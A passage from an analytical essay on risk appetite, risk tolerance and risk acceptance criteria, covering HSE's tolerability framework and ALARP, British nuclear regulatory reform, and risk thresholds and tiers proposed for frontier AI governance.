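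Other authorities also don't clearly separate the two terms. The original British standard on risk management, BS 31100, defined appetite as whatever risk an organisation would "seek, accept or tolerate", so appetite included tolerated risk. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, advises boards to approve a single "risk appetite and tolerance statement" for operational risk, according to the textbook chapter *Risk Appetite*. Boultwood (2025), writing for an association of risk professionals, describes appetite thresholds as boundaries on the level of tolerable risk.

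Specialists mix up the definitions too. Hillson and Murray-Webster attribute the British wording to ISO's Guide 73, whose definition uses "pursue or retain" instead. A company that expects its staff to remember a fine distinction between the terms is probably asking too much.

A company with only one limit can use the two terms interchangeably without harm. If any loss above €10 million requires the board's approval and no other figure has consequences, the company can call that figure its appetite or its tolerance. The distinction becomes useful when two figures require different responses. In 2011, Marks described an arrangement in which performance suffers when risk leaves the range the company wants, and action becomes more urgent when risk exceeds what the company can absorb. Staff can follow that rule whatever the figures are called, provided someone has written down the response to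 each.

If a board treats risk appetite and risk tolerance as the same idea, it may decide how much risk it wants without asking how much it could survive. The Institute of Risk Management observes that most British banks would have been expected to define their risk appetite before the financial crisis, and that none would have said it wanted to risk collapse. A bank needs to estimate how much risk it can bear as well as state how much it wants.

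### Can anyone have an appetite for risk?

Some critics would rather drop the word "appetite". Marshall and colleagues argue that "risk appetite" is a category error because appetites are for rewards, whereas risk either threatens a reward or accompanies the pursuit of one. A manager who can earn the same profit with less risk will normally do so, unless she has been confused by an instruction to have a higher risk appetite.

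The Institute of Risk Management, which supports the concept of risk appetite, reports a case that matches the confusion Marshall and colleagues fear. An organisation concluded that it was "hungry" for IT risk and relaxed many of its normal controls on developing new systems. At least two major projects failed, and most of the board resigned or lost their posts. The organisation presumably wanted better systems, and a willingness to take risks was only a means of getting them. Dropping basic controls added risk without adding reward. The Institute doesn't name the organisation, so the case is only an anecdote. The Institute doubts that the comparison with hunger is always helpful and prefers to compare risk appetite with the instinct to fight or flee.

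The objection goes too far as a point of logic. The philosophers Stefánsson and Bradley discuss theories of rational choice that can separate attitudes to risk itself from desires for concrete goods. If such theories are right, a person can like or dislike a gamble for its riskiness, apart from the prizes. Marshall and colleagues themselves allow one such case, the person who takes risks for the thrill. But shareholders do not usually want such a person running their company, so "risk appetite" remains a misleading description of what most boards want.

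### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

Marshall and colleagues' remaining arguments are about what happens when an organisation adopts an official risk appetite. Their headings come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1991 classified the standard objections to social reforms as futility (the reform will not work), perversity (it will worsen the problem) and jeopardy (it will endanger earlier gains).

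Marshall and colleagues argue that stating a risk appetite is futile because it can limit only the risks that an organisation has identified and measured, which are always a subset of the risks it faces. Organisations also find it hard to agree on what to measure, including whether to count damage to reputation as well as financial losses, and whether to consider other affected people as well as shareholders. Marshall and colleagues cite the British bank HBOS in the early 2000s, where Paul Moore, the head of group regulatory risk, reported that the growth in sales of financial products was unsustainable. He eventually lost his job.

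The HBOS case is weak evidence that risk appetite is a futile concept. Moore had seen the danger and reported it, so the bank did not fail to measure the risk. By Marshall and colleagues' own account, the bank would not curb the risk because it was profitable. It would have resisted a limit whatever the limit was called.

Marshall and colleagues argue that an official risk appetite may perversely lead people to hide the risks they take. They draw on the theory of risk compensation, which holds that people who feel safer take more risks until they return to the level of risk they prefer. Traders who see themselves as fearless may resent a limit, test it and hide what they are doing. Marshall and colleagues expect this to be worst in companies where narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic behaviour is common, and they believe such behaviour is increasing in large financial companies.

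All this is conjecture, as their paper is a conceptual review and does not compare companies with and without a stated appetite. The mechanism would also apply to any limit that employees dislike, so even if the conjecture is right, it gives no reason to replace appetite with criteria or thresholds.

Marshall and colleagues argue that risk appetite puts the standing of risk managers in jeopardy. If it fails, senior executives may also lose patience with better methods, such as scenario workshops or Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs to show the spread of possible results. They cite Michael Power, a professor of accounting, who in 2009 blamed an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite for the intellectual failure of enterprise risk management during the financial crisis.

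Despite these objections, Marshall and colleagues want organisations to keep the concept. They recommend using it mainly to change behaviour, alongside measures such as stricter codes on treating customers fairly, and they expect the work to take decades.

### Criteria instead of appetite

Marks has moved further away from the word "appetite". In 2011 he liked and used ISO's definitions, although he already regarded appetite and tolerance as kinds of risk criteria, because people use both to judge whether a level of risk is acceptable. By 2018, in *What is risk appetite and how does it differ from risk tolerance?*, he preferred to talk about criteria, or about policies that companies already have, such as investment guidelines, delegations of authority and stop-loss limits, which require a trader to sell once losses reach a set amount.

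His main reason is that nobody can judge a level of risk without considering the reward. Suppose a company has an appetite for losses of up to €10 million. One project could lose €12 million but would probably earn €100 million. Another could lose €8 million and would probably earn €100,000. A limit on losses alone would rule out the first project and allow the second. A post on the blog of the software company SAP (2016) makes the similar criticism that companies often express their appetite as the money they are willing to lose in pursuit of an objective, which is at best one factor in deciding whether to accept a risk.

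Changing the name would not solve this problem, because "Reject any project that could lose more than €10 million" is a risk criterion and gives the same bad result. Marks's proposal helps only if the criteria take the reward into account. There is also good reason to keep some limits that ignore the reward. If a loss of €12 million would bankrupt the company, its directors may have to refuse the project that would probably earn €100 million. They could justify the refusal by the company's capacity, without mentioning appetite.

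Marks also put the question to a group of risk practitioners he respected. Most agreed that the concept was flawed and had limited practical value, but that companies could not ignore it because regulators insist on it, at least in financial services. Because a critic picked the group, the majority view is weak evidence of what the profession thinks, and the replies in favour of appetite are more informative. One practitioner thought that the conversation in which directors and the chief executive agree on boundaries mattered most, and that the written statement could be very simple if it reflected that conversation. Another pointed out that British regulators want to understand each institution's appetite because one institution's risks can threaten the whole economy.

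### A word for gain applied to injury

Engineers Australia, a professional body, objects that statements of risk appetite treat all risks as having the same underlying nature, when market risks are quite different from safety risks. In business, "risk appetite" often means that an outstanding result can justify taking greater chances. An investor can reason this way about her own savings, but a construction company can't do so about its workers' safety, because a larger profit for the company doesn't benefit a worker who is injured in a fall.

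Rittenberg and Martens describe a company that ignored many health and safety regulations and had what they call a high risk appetite for fines. They criticise it for failing to appreciate that the government might shut it down. Both the fines and the shutdown are costs to the company, and their analysis does not mention the employees who might be injured.

Declaring a low appetite for harm is better, but it gives little guidance. A health care organisation in the same paper declares that its lowest risk appetite relates to safety and compliance, which establishes only that safety has priority over its other objectives. It then undertakes to reduce the risks from its equipment and premises to "reasonably practicable" levels. Staff can act on that undertaking, which resembles the ALARP rule from safety regulation.

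Boultwood gives the example of a large financial institution with zero tolerance for worker deaths. This makes sense as a statement of how seriously the institution would treat a death. But no employer could comply with it as a limit on risk, because any company whose staff drive to meetings accepts some chance that one of them will die on the way.

ISO's definition of appetite includes risks that an organisation merely retains, so defenders of the term can argue that a company can have an appetite for a risk it dislikes. But the definition still concerns only what the organisation is willing to do, so the residents near the chlorine store would have the same complaint if the firm called its limit a retained risk.

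### Aven's defence

Terje Aven, the first-named author of the Society for Risk Analysis glossary, argues in *On the Meaning and Use of the Risk Appetite Concept* (2013) that risk appetite has a role in risk management if people interpret it suitably. He also argues that some definitions of risk support the concept well and others do not. The definitions he examines range from those based on expected values and probabilities to those based on uncertainty.

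The concept of risk appetite works poorly if risk is defined as expected loss. Suppose a company's appetite is an expected loss of €1 million a year. A certain cost of €1 million and a 1% chance of losing €100 million both fit this appetite exactly, but the company might easily pay the first and not survive the €100 million loss. It would also be strange to call a willingness to pay a fixed bill an appetite for risk.

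A definition that lists each possible loss with its probability distinguishes between these cases, but it treats a well-supported probability the same as a guess. A lender may know from thousands of past loans that about 1% of its borrowers default. It may also guess that a foreign government has a 1% chance of seizing its assets. Its directors could reasonably accept the risk of default and refuse the risk of seizure, even if the same sum is at stake, because they have little evidence for the second figure.

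Definitions based on uncertainty can take account of that difference. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* (Aven, 2011) separates the concept of risk, which it bases on events, consequences and uncertainties, from the quantities people use to model it. On this view, an organisation with a risk appetite is willing to take on activities with uncertain consequences to get something it values. This fits both the glossary's definition, which includes the pursuit of values or interests, and Marshall and colleagues' point that people want the reward and not the risk.

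The disadvantage is a loss of precision. If part of the risk is ignorance that cannot be quantified, no single figure can express the company's whole appetite, and an auditor will find it harder to check whether the company has exceeded it. A board could still set figures for the risks it can measure and require separate approval for activities whose risk estimates rest on little evidence.

Aven also relates appetite to risk seeking and risk acceptability. In economics, a risk-seeking person prefers a gamble to a certain payment equal to the gamble's average result. For example, an even chance of gaining €3 million or losing €1 million is worth €1 million on average. A cautious company might take this gamble if the alternative were nothing, but would prefer a certain €1 million, so it has an appetite for the risk without being risk-seeking.

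Aven notes that most definitions of appetite have some link to acceptability, but a risk can be within an organisation's appetite and still be unacceptable. It may be illegal, offer too little in return, or fall on people who gain nothing from it. Appetite is most useful when an organisation is deciding how much of its own money to stake on uncertain ventures. To approve or reject a particular risk, a manager also needs to measure it, estimate the benefit, and consider anyone else who would bear the harm.

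## What are risk acceptance criteria, and is a tolerable risk an acceptable one?

Risk acceptance criteria are rules, set in advance, for when a company may take a risk. A company can write its own, but a regulator often writes them when an activity could kill workers or neighbours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has published a detailed account of its criteria. They are based on a distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk that ISO/IEC Guide 51 does not make.

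### The British distinction

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in 1988 and revised the document after another inquiry. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), this use of the word "tolerable" was new. Until then, people had tended to leave industrial risks to experts, many of whom believed the public could not understand the figures.

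HSE states that "tolerability" does not mean "acceptability". People tolerate a risk if they will live with it in return for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk if they will take it "pretty well as it is". Most people accept the risk of lightning, which HSE put at about 1 in 10 million a year, and do little about it. A resident may tolerate a chlorine store for the jobs it brings and still expect the firm to keep looking for safer tanks.

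*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to every hazard HSE regulates. It describes tolerability as the willingness of "society as a whole" to live with a risk, and acknowledges that some people may still object. A chlorine store can therefore be tolerable in HSE's sense even if some of its neighbours would refuse it. ISO's "risk tolerance" can lead to a different conclusion, because it can refer to the neighbours' own readiness to bear the risk.

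### Three regions and their limits

HSE divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, the risk is so high that HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. In the tolerable region, the activity may go ahead if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is comparable to risks people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions.

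The limits give one person's chance of dying from the activity in a year:

| Limit | Annual risk of death | HSE's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk for workers | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| Highest tolerable risk for the public | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times lower than the limit for workers |
| Benchmark for the public near new nuclear power stations | 1 in 100,000 | New stations can broadly achieve it |
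| Upper edge of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in 1,000,000 | Adds very little to the ordinary risks of life |

The limit for workers comes from risks that people already ran. In 1992 only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year. HSE inferred that this was roughly the highest risk workers would put up with. The inference is weak, since a miner with no other job open to him may take a risk he thinks is far too high.

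The limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, depends on a round factor of ten, though HSE noted that it matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. By 1999, according to HSE's later statistics, that risk was 1 in 16,800, but the limit had not changed.

It also matters whose risk a limit covers. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point, suggested limiting the average risk to workers at a plant to 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because the average depends on which workers it includes. Suppose 100 workers each face a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the average also includes 900 office staff who face no risk, it falls to 1 in 10,000, although nobody is any safer.

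Limits on individual risk are the same whether people die separately or in one disaster, so HSE added a limit for large accidents. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a study of industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

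The cost of avoiding a risk can change the limit too. HSE advises planning authorities against most new housing near a hazardous plant if the residents' risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000 a year. People already living there could face ten times that risk before it passed the limit for the public. HSE reasons that refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little, while making existing ones safer can cost a great deal.

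### What ALARP requires

An operator whose risk is below the upper limit still has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The leading case on what this means is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An operator may refuse a precaution only if this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a precaution is still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

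Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 500 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and a new safety system would cut that risk by 80%. Over 25 years, the system would prevent one death on average. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million, which means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Ignoring any discounting of future benefits, if costs only had to match benefits, the operator could refuse to pay more than £1 million for the system.

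Gross disproportion raises that figure. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce on British nuclear regulation, describes how the nuclear industry applies the test. When the regulator treats a risk as barely tolerable, an operator can refuse a safety measure only if it costs at least ten times its benefit. When the regulator treats the risk as broadly acceptable, the factor is one. With a factor of ten, the operator of the chemical plant would have to pay up to £10 million. If the neighbours' initial risk were only 1 in a million, the same 80% cut would prevent a hundredth of a death over 25 years, and with a factor of one the operator would have to pay up to £10,000.

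The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, holds all operators to the same standard, regardless of whether they can afford a precaution. A company therefore cannot use a small budget to justify a higher risk, although its risk appetite might well depend on that budget.

Most employers never do this arithmetic. HSE expects them to start with established good practice, assuming that someone weighed the costs and risks when the practice was adopted. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must stay on no matter how briefly anyone uses the machine.

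HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major accident hazards, confirms that risks in the middle region are tolerable only when they are ALARP. The level of such a risk therefore doesn't determine whether it is tolerable. For example, two firms might each run a chlorine store that exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year. If one firm has taken every reasonably practicable precaution and the other has refused to buy a cheap valve that would halve the risk, only the first firm's risk is tolerable.

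The legal duty does not end when a risk becomes broadly acceptable. HSE's inspectors will usually turn their attention elsewhere, but the operator must still take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable. There may be few of these left, because so little risk remains that even a modest expense can be out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

### Two meanings of "acceptable"

HSE calls its regions "unacceptable", "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable". A tolerable risk is acceptable in the sense that someone may take it, but not in the sense that nobody needs to reduce it any further. The chlorine firm that has taken every reasonable precaution may run its risk of 1 in 50,000, but it must keep checking whether new technology has made a further reduction affordable.

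Barnes and HSE used "acceptable" differently in their exchange over Hinkley Point. Barnes proposed a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year as the limit of acceptability for members of the public. HSE interpreted this as the level at which Barnes would find the new station acceptable, rather than the highest risk that anyone should tolerate from any industrial plant. HSE therefore adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations and kept 1 in 10,000 a year as the general limit.

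Guide 51 treats "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms and uses a single level to decide whether a product needs more work. A power saw whose risk is at that level counts as safe, whereas in HSE's framework a tolerable risk comes with a duty to look for improvements.

The two approaches are closer in practice than this suggests, and a manufacturer could end up with the same saw under either. Guide 51 allows for cost when setting the tolerable level, while HSE fixes an outer limit and considers cost afterwards.

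Moving a figure from one approach to the other is dangerous. A company that treated HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 as the tolerable level in Guide 51 could stop reducing a risk when it was still a hundred times higher than the level HSE considers broadly acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues also don't make HSE's distinction, since they use "tolerability limits" as another name for limits on acceptable risk. This does no harm to their argument, because they are mainly asking whether an activity may go ahead, and the answer is the same for risks HSE calls tolerable and those it calls broadly acceptable.

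### Criteria that are not limits

Some acceptance criteria consist only of a limit, such as the American aviation limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would average one catastrophic failure per century. The limit is the same whatever it costs to meet, and the rule does not require a manufacturer that meets it to reduce the risk further.

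HSE found that regulators' criteria draw on three ideas. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by limiting the risk to which anyone may be exposed. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances.

Each approach has faults when used alone. HSE warns that equity-based limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, while comparing costs and benefits sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. A strict technology rule could require furniture makers to install the clean rooms that medicine factories use. HSE's framework combines all three approaches. The upper limit protects individuals, the ALARP test weighs costs against benefits, and good practice sets the minimum controls in every region.

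Best available technology (BAT) is a criterion in its own right. It is useful when nobody can estimate the risk well, because an inspector can check whether a factory has installed a filter without knowing how many lives the filter will save. British nuclear operators must apply both BAT, which is used in environmental protection, and ALARP. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) gives principles for applying both in the nuclear industry.

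If acceptability depends on consent, the same risk can be acceptable for a person who agrees to it and unacceptable for one who does not. This test suits a drug trial with volunteers much better than a chlorine store, where a single objector among thousands of residents could stop the project. HSE's limits are for cases like the store, in which people do not choose the risk individually.

The French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as an existing one. Ziosi and colleagues describe its use in European transport regulation. If passengers on existing railways suffer two deaths for every billion kilometres they travel, a new railway may not have a higher rate. The rule can be applied without agreement on how much risk is acceptable in the abstract, but someone must choose the existing system to compare against.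 If that system has a poor safety record, the rule allows the new one to be equally poor.

That choice of baseline has become a problem for frontier AI, where developers often assess how much risk a new model adds to what already exists. Some compare it with their own previous model and others with a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can let total risk rise without anyone noticing. If each new model adds 5% to the risk and becomes the baseline for its successor, ten models will raise the risk by about 63%. Comparing total risk with a fixed limit would reveal this growth, provided that someone could estimate the total.

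Regulators can also ban an activity without setting any figure. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because workers' exposure was so difficult to control. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, HSE's three categories can apply to a risk whether or not anyone can quantify it.

### Thresholds as one kind of criterion

Koessler and colleagues treat risk thresholds as one kind of risk acceptance criterion. A criterion is any condition under which a risk is acceptable, while a threshold is a maximum likelihood and severity of harm. The aviation limit is both, but BAT and consent are only criteria. Koessler and colleagues class capability thresholds, the limits on what an AI model can do, as a separate kind of criterion.

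Koessler and colleagues found that other authors do not agree on how risk thresholds relate to risk acceptance criteria. Some seem to use the two terms for the same thing, others seem to reserve "threshold" for criteria with numbers, and most never make the relationship clear. Koessler and colleagues allow thresholds in words, such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low", although these appear to be very uncommon in regulation.

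Their classification is the most useful of these because it covers rules that regulators apply. If every criterion had to be a threshold, ALARP would not be a criterion, because the level at which a risk becomes ALARP differs from plant to plant. The ALARP framework has thresholds at its upper and lower boundaries and, between them, a rule that is not a threshold.

The lower boundary is less clearly a risk acceptance criterion. An operator may run a risk on either side of 1 in a million, provided that the risk is ALARP, so the figure determines how hard the regulator will press for improvements, not whether the risk is permissible. Koessler and colleagues allow for this by describing several thresholds, which divide risks into tiers and trigger different responses.

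Limits on workers' exposure to chemicals are also hard to classify. In 2001 Britain had maximum exposure limits for substances that had serious effects on health and no known safe level. HSE placed these limits at the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable exposure, and employers still had to reduce exposure below them as far as was reasonably practicable. The limits were concentrations in the air rather than probabilities of harm, because the data were seldom good enough to calculate a probability. By Koessler and colleagues' definition, this makes them limits on a measurable cause of harm, much like capability thresholds for AI, rather than risk thresholds.

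### What the criteria assume about fairness

Inger Lise Johansen (2010) and Erik Vanem (2012) examined the ethical basis of risk acceptance criteria. Koessler and colleagues, who draw on Vanem, observe that the choice of criterion may reflect an ethical viewpoint that people rarely state. They name utility, fairness and human rights as the common principles, and suggest that risk thresholds rely most on utility because thresholds concern outcomes and general welfare.

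HSE classifies fixed limits the other way, as expressions of equity. The difference arises because a limit on total deaths reflects utility, while a limit on each person's risk reflects equity. Suppose one plant exposes 10 people to a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year, and another exposes 10,000 people to a risk of 1 in a million. Each causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, so a limit on total deaths treats the plants alike. But HSE's limit for the public would forbid the first plant, however large its benefits, because the plant imposes too much risk on each of the 10 people.

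Designers of thresholds can build other principles into them. Koessler and colleagues cite stricter limits for American oil and gas facilities near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are particularly vulnerable. They also mention public consultation, which gives the people affected a say in the limit without requiring each of them to consent.

### Do fixed criteria do harm?

In 2005 Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem questioned the use of fixed acceptance criteria in offshore oil and gas. They were concerned that such criteria direct attention to meeting a figure instead of finding the best overall solution. Suppose one design for an oil platform meets the limit and costs £500 million, while another costs £501 million and halves the risk. A company that looks only at the limit will choose the cheaper design.

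ALARP is a good reply to this objection, because it would require the company to buy the safer platform unless the extra £1 million were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The objection is therefore strongest where limits apply without ALARP, or where engineers neglect the duty to reduce risk further.

Uncertainty is a harder problem. HSE calls its own figures for nuclear risk "unavoidably broad estimates" and concludes that human error and other factors outside the calculations could make a large release nearly ten times as likely. With that much uncertainty, it makes little sense to approve a plant at 0.9 in 10,000 and reject one at 1.1 in 10,000.

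HSE answers that its limits are guidelines for people to interpret with common sense, and that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. An average can hide small groups at much higher risk, but the figure supports HSE's view that risks are controlled mostly through ALARP and good practice. Public concern can also lead HSE to act when the risk is low. It took firm action on gas safety although gas killed only about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, partly because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple checks.

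Industry may use the figures more rigidly than HSE intended. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 document. But HSE now introduces the document by saying it would not expect the average dutyholder (the person or company with the legal duty) to look at it.

Fingleton found that operators and regulators treat ONR's radiation targets as objectives to meet, at considerable cost and with no meaningful benefit to health, although ONR uses them to mark the point at which its inspectors need not look further. ONR derives one of these targets from HSE's figure of 1 in a million. It assumes that each sievert, a unit of radiation dose, adds 5% to a person's risk of death, and that the risk stays proportional to the dose even when doses are tiny. Dividing 1 in a million by 5% gives 0.02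 thousandths of a sievert a year, less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain normally receives.

Aven and Vinnem feared that companies would stop reducing risk once they met a lenient limit, whereas Fingleton objects that they spend too much to meet a strict one. Both problems arise when companies aim for a number instead of judging whether the next precaution is worth taking.

Criteria without figures, such as good practice, can have the same effect. When Hitachi GE proposed a reactor for Britain, some inspectors objected to the position of its fuel pool because the reactor at Sizewell had a 30-centimetre limit on lifting, which they regarded as good practice. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. The regulator accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

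Fingleton's evidence also has limits. The taskforce was set up to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety, and its report does not directly cite the evidence for its case studies. The examples show that costly overreaction happens, but not how often it happens or how many accidents the same caution has prevented.

Koessler and colleagues defend thresholds on other grounds. A threshold helps ensure that people act on a risk estimate. It can also apply the same standard to different dangers, so that a company does not spend heavily on one while neglecting another that could kill as many people. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a strict rule, and recommend that thresholds inform decisions about frontier AI without determining them.

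### Who should set the criteria?

Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven argued in 2012 that authorities, not industry, should define risk acceptance criteria, because an oil company does not bear all the losses from an accident. If a blowout would cost the company £1 billion and fishermen, coastal towns and taxpayers another £3 billion, a company that considers only its own loss will set too lenient a limit. The argument applies equally to the chlorine firm. It is weaker for risks that fall entirely on a company's shareholders, so directors can reasonably set their own limits on financial losses.

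Koessler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for frontier AI, and describe regulators as ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. But HSE, itself a regulator, wrote in 1992 that Parliament and the public, not the regulatory authorities, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. Fingleton argues that governments then failed to give enough guidance, so regulators had to fill the gap. He recommends that the government define what is tolerable and that regulators apply the definition, because deciding what is tolerable is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity.

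Elected ministers have a better claim than inspectors to decide how much risk the public should bear for cheaper electricity. But ministers who have promised new power stations, like operators, have a reason to choose a lenient limit. HSE said in 1992 that it could normally decide whether to license a nuclear plant without interference from government departments or the industry. If ministers set the limit, it becomes more important that they publish their reasons and that an independent body estimates the risk.

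In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government accepted Fingleton's assessment that regulation had become overly cautious. It promised Parliament that it would convene an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret HSE's framework in the nuclear sector. The law firm Reed Smith's briefing, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, gave June 2026 as the panel's deadline. ONR has also consulted on revising the principles its inspectors use, and the final version is expected in December 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*.

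The meaning of gross disproportion is also disputed. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that the UK's highest court examined the test in 2011. Lord Mance, one of the judges, called it "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", since the law requires only that an employer do everything reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding, and ONR's guidance still describes gross disproportion as the usual test.

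Fingleton wants to replace the "grossly disproportionate" test with one of whether a precaution is proportionate, considering the hazard, the number of people at risk, the cost, and whether the precaution would prevent a desirable activity. For the chemical plant with 500 neighbours, this could reduce the maximum the operator must spend from £10 million to nearer £1 million, even if the limit of 1 in 10,000 stayed the same. According to Reed Smith, the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests it intends to keep the test and settle its meaning.

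## Is a risk tier a criterion or only a category?

On a single scale, one threshold creates two tiers, one for risks that meet it and one for risks that exceed it. Each further threshold adds a tier, so HSE's two figures, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, produce three regions.

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) explain in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of dangers facing the country, divides likelihood into five categories, with cut-offs at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The register also has five categories of impact, so its risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, has 25 cells. The designer of a matrix usually groups the cells into fewer tiers, often by colour. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces a defence standard's matrix, which has 24 cells but only four classes, A to D. The number of tiers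 therefore depends on how the designer groups the cells as well as on the cut-offs.

### When a tier becomes a criterion

If the register puts a flood in the 1% to 5% category, readers learn roughly how likely the flood is, but not whether the government should put up with that risk. A tier becomes a risk acceptance criterion only when someone attaches to it a verdict, such as "reject", or a response that people must carry out before they may take the risk.

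In the defence standard, the class of a risk determines how senior a manager must be to approve it. The class is therefore an acceptance criterion, because nobody may take the risk without the right approval. A hospital might use the same four letters only to decide which risks to discuss first at its monthly meeting. It would then have an order of priority, but no rule about which risks it may take.

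Some tier names, such as "unacceptable", include a verdict on whether the risk is acceptable, but others, such as "high", do not. Two managers can therefore agree that a risk is high and disagree about whether to take it. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which supports the work of the European Food Safety Authority, recommends clearly defining each level in a matrix, ideally by what it implies for the assessment's conclusion.

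Two companies can have the same risk tiers but different acceptance criteria. Suppose both set cut-offs at a 1% and a 10% chance of a serious accident. One refuses every project in the top tier, while the other allows such projects if the board approves. The terms "tier" and "criterion" are interchangeable only when a single cut-off separates "accept" from "reject".

### The Oxford proposal for AI

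*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo on advanced AI based on a meeting of experts, defines risk tiers as categories based on expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards and other responses will apply. By this definition a tier always includes a response, so the bare likelihood categories in the National Risk Register would not be risk tiers. Later, the memo describes responses as something that risk managers can attach to each tier. This looser description is more useful, because people can agree on the tiers before they agree on the responses.

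The memo suggests four tiers of risk, labelled "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". The number of tiers and the cut-offs between them should depend on society's risk tolerance and on the sources of the risk. If society would bear a 2% chance of some harm but not a 3% chance, the cut-off belongs between the two, and an AI system's tier depends on which side its estimated risk falls. Caputo and colleagues leave open how to find out what society would tolerate, but they suggest using surveys or inferring it from people's behaviour, which is how HSE set its limit for workers.

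Their example of a risk matrix contains four verdicts:

| Harm | Acceptable chance | Unacceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively insignificant | 85% | 95% |
| Serious | 1% | 5% |

A single limit on expected harm could produce these verdicts only if the serious harm were between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. If the insignificant harm counts as 1 unit, the limit must be between 0.85 and 0.95 units, say 0.9. If the serious harm counts as 50 units, a 1% chance of it comes to 0.5 units, which is under the limit, and a 5% chance comes to 2.5, which is over it. If the serious harm counts as 1,000 units, even a 1% chance comes to 10 units, which is over the limit, although the memo treats that risk as acceptable.

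A serious AI accident could easily be thousands of times worse than a trivial one. A society that agreed with all four verdicts would then need a separate probability limit for each level of severity. The percentages are only illustrations, but they suggest that "expected harm" in the memo's definition is shorthand for likelihood and severity rather than their product.

Caputo and colleagues prefer tiers based on quantitative estimates. They consider cybersecurity a promising field for these, because organisations already report many attacks, and because minor harms from AI will probably appear before major ones. Where the nature of a risk makes measurement impossible, they recommend tiers based on scenarios. The top tier would represent the full harmful scenario, and lower tiers partial versions of it. Where scenarios don't work either, they fall back on tiers based on the AI system's capabilities.

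Each step down this list removes information about the amount of risk. A quantitative tier could mean a 1% to 5% chance of a cyberattack that costs €1 billion. A scenario tier describes the attack but need not include its probability. A capability tier might mean only that the system can find certain kinds of software flaw. People may still call it a risk tier, but its boundaries are capability thresholds. Developers often define their own named levels this way.

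The same tiers can also support different kinds of acceptance criteria. Under what the memo calls a risk budget, a developer may choose any combination of safeguards that moves its system into a low enough tier. The criterion is then a limit on residual risk. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards, such as strong protection against model theft, for every system in a tier, whatever they cost. Such requirements resemble the technology-based criteria in HSE's classification. Caputo and colleagues think this stricter approach may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

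Under a risk budget, the tier has to describe the risk after safeguards. If a rule forbids releasing any "dangerous" system, a developer needs to know whether the word applies to the system with or without its safeguards, because the safeguards could make a dangerous system acceptable. The memo adds that if attackers can remove the safeguards, an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier even with them.

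### The EU AI Act's categories

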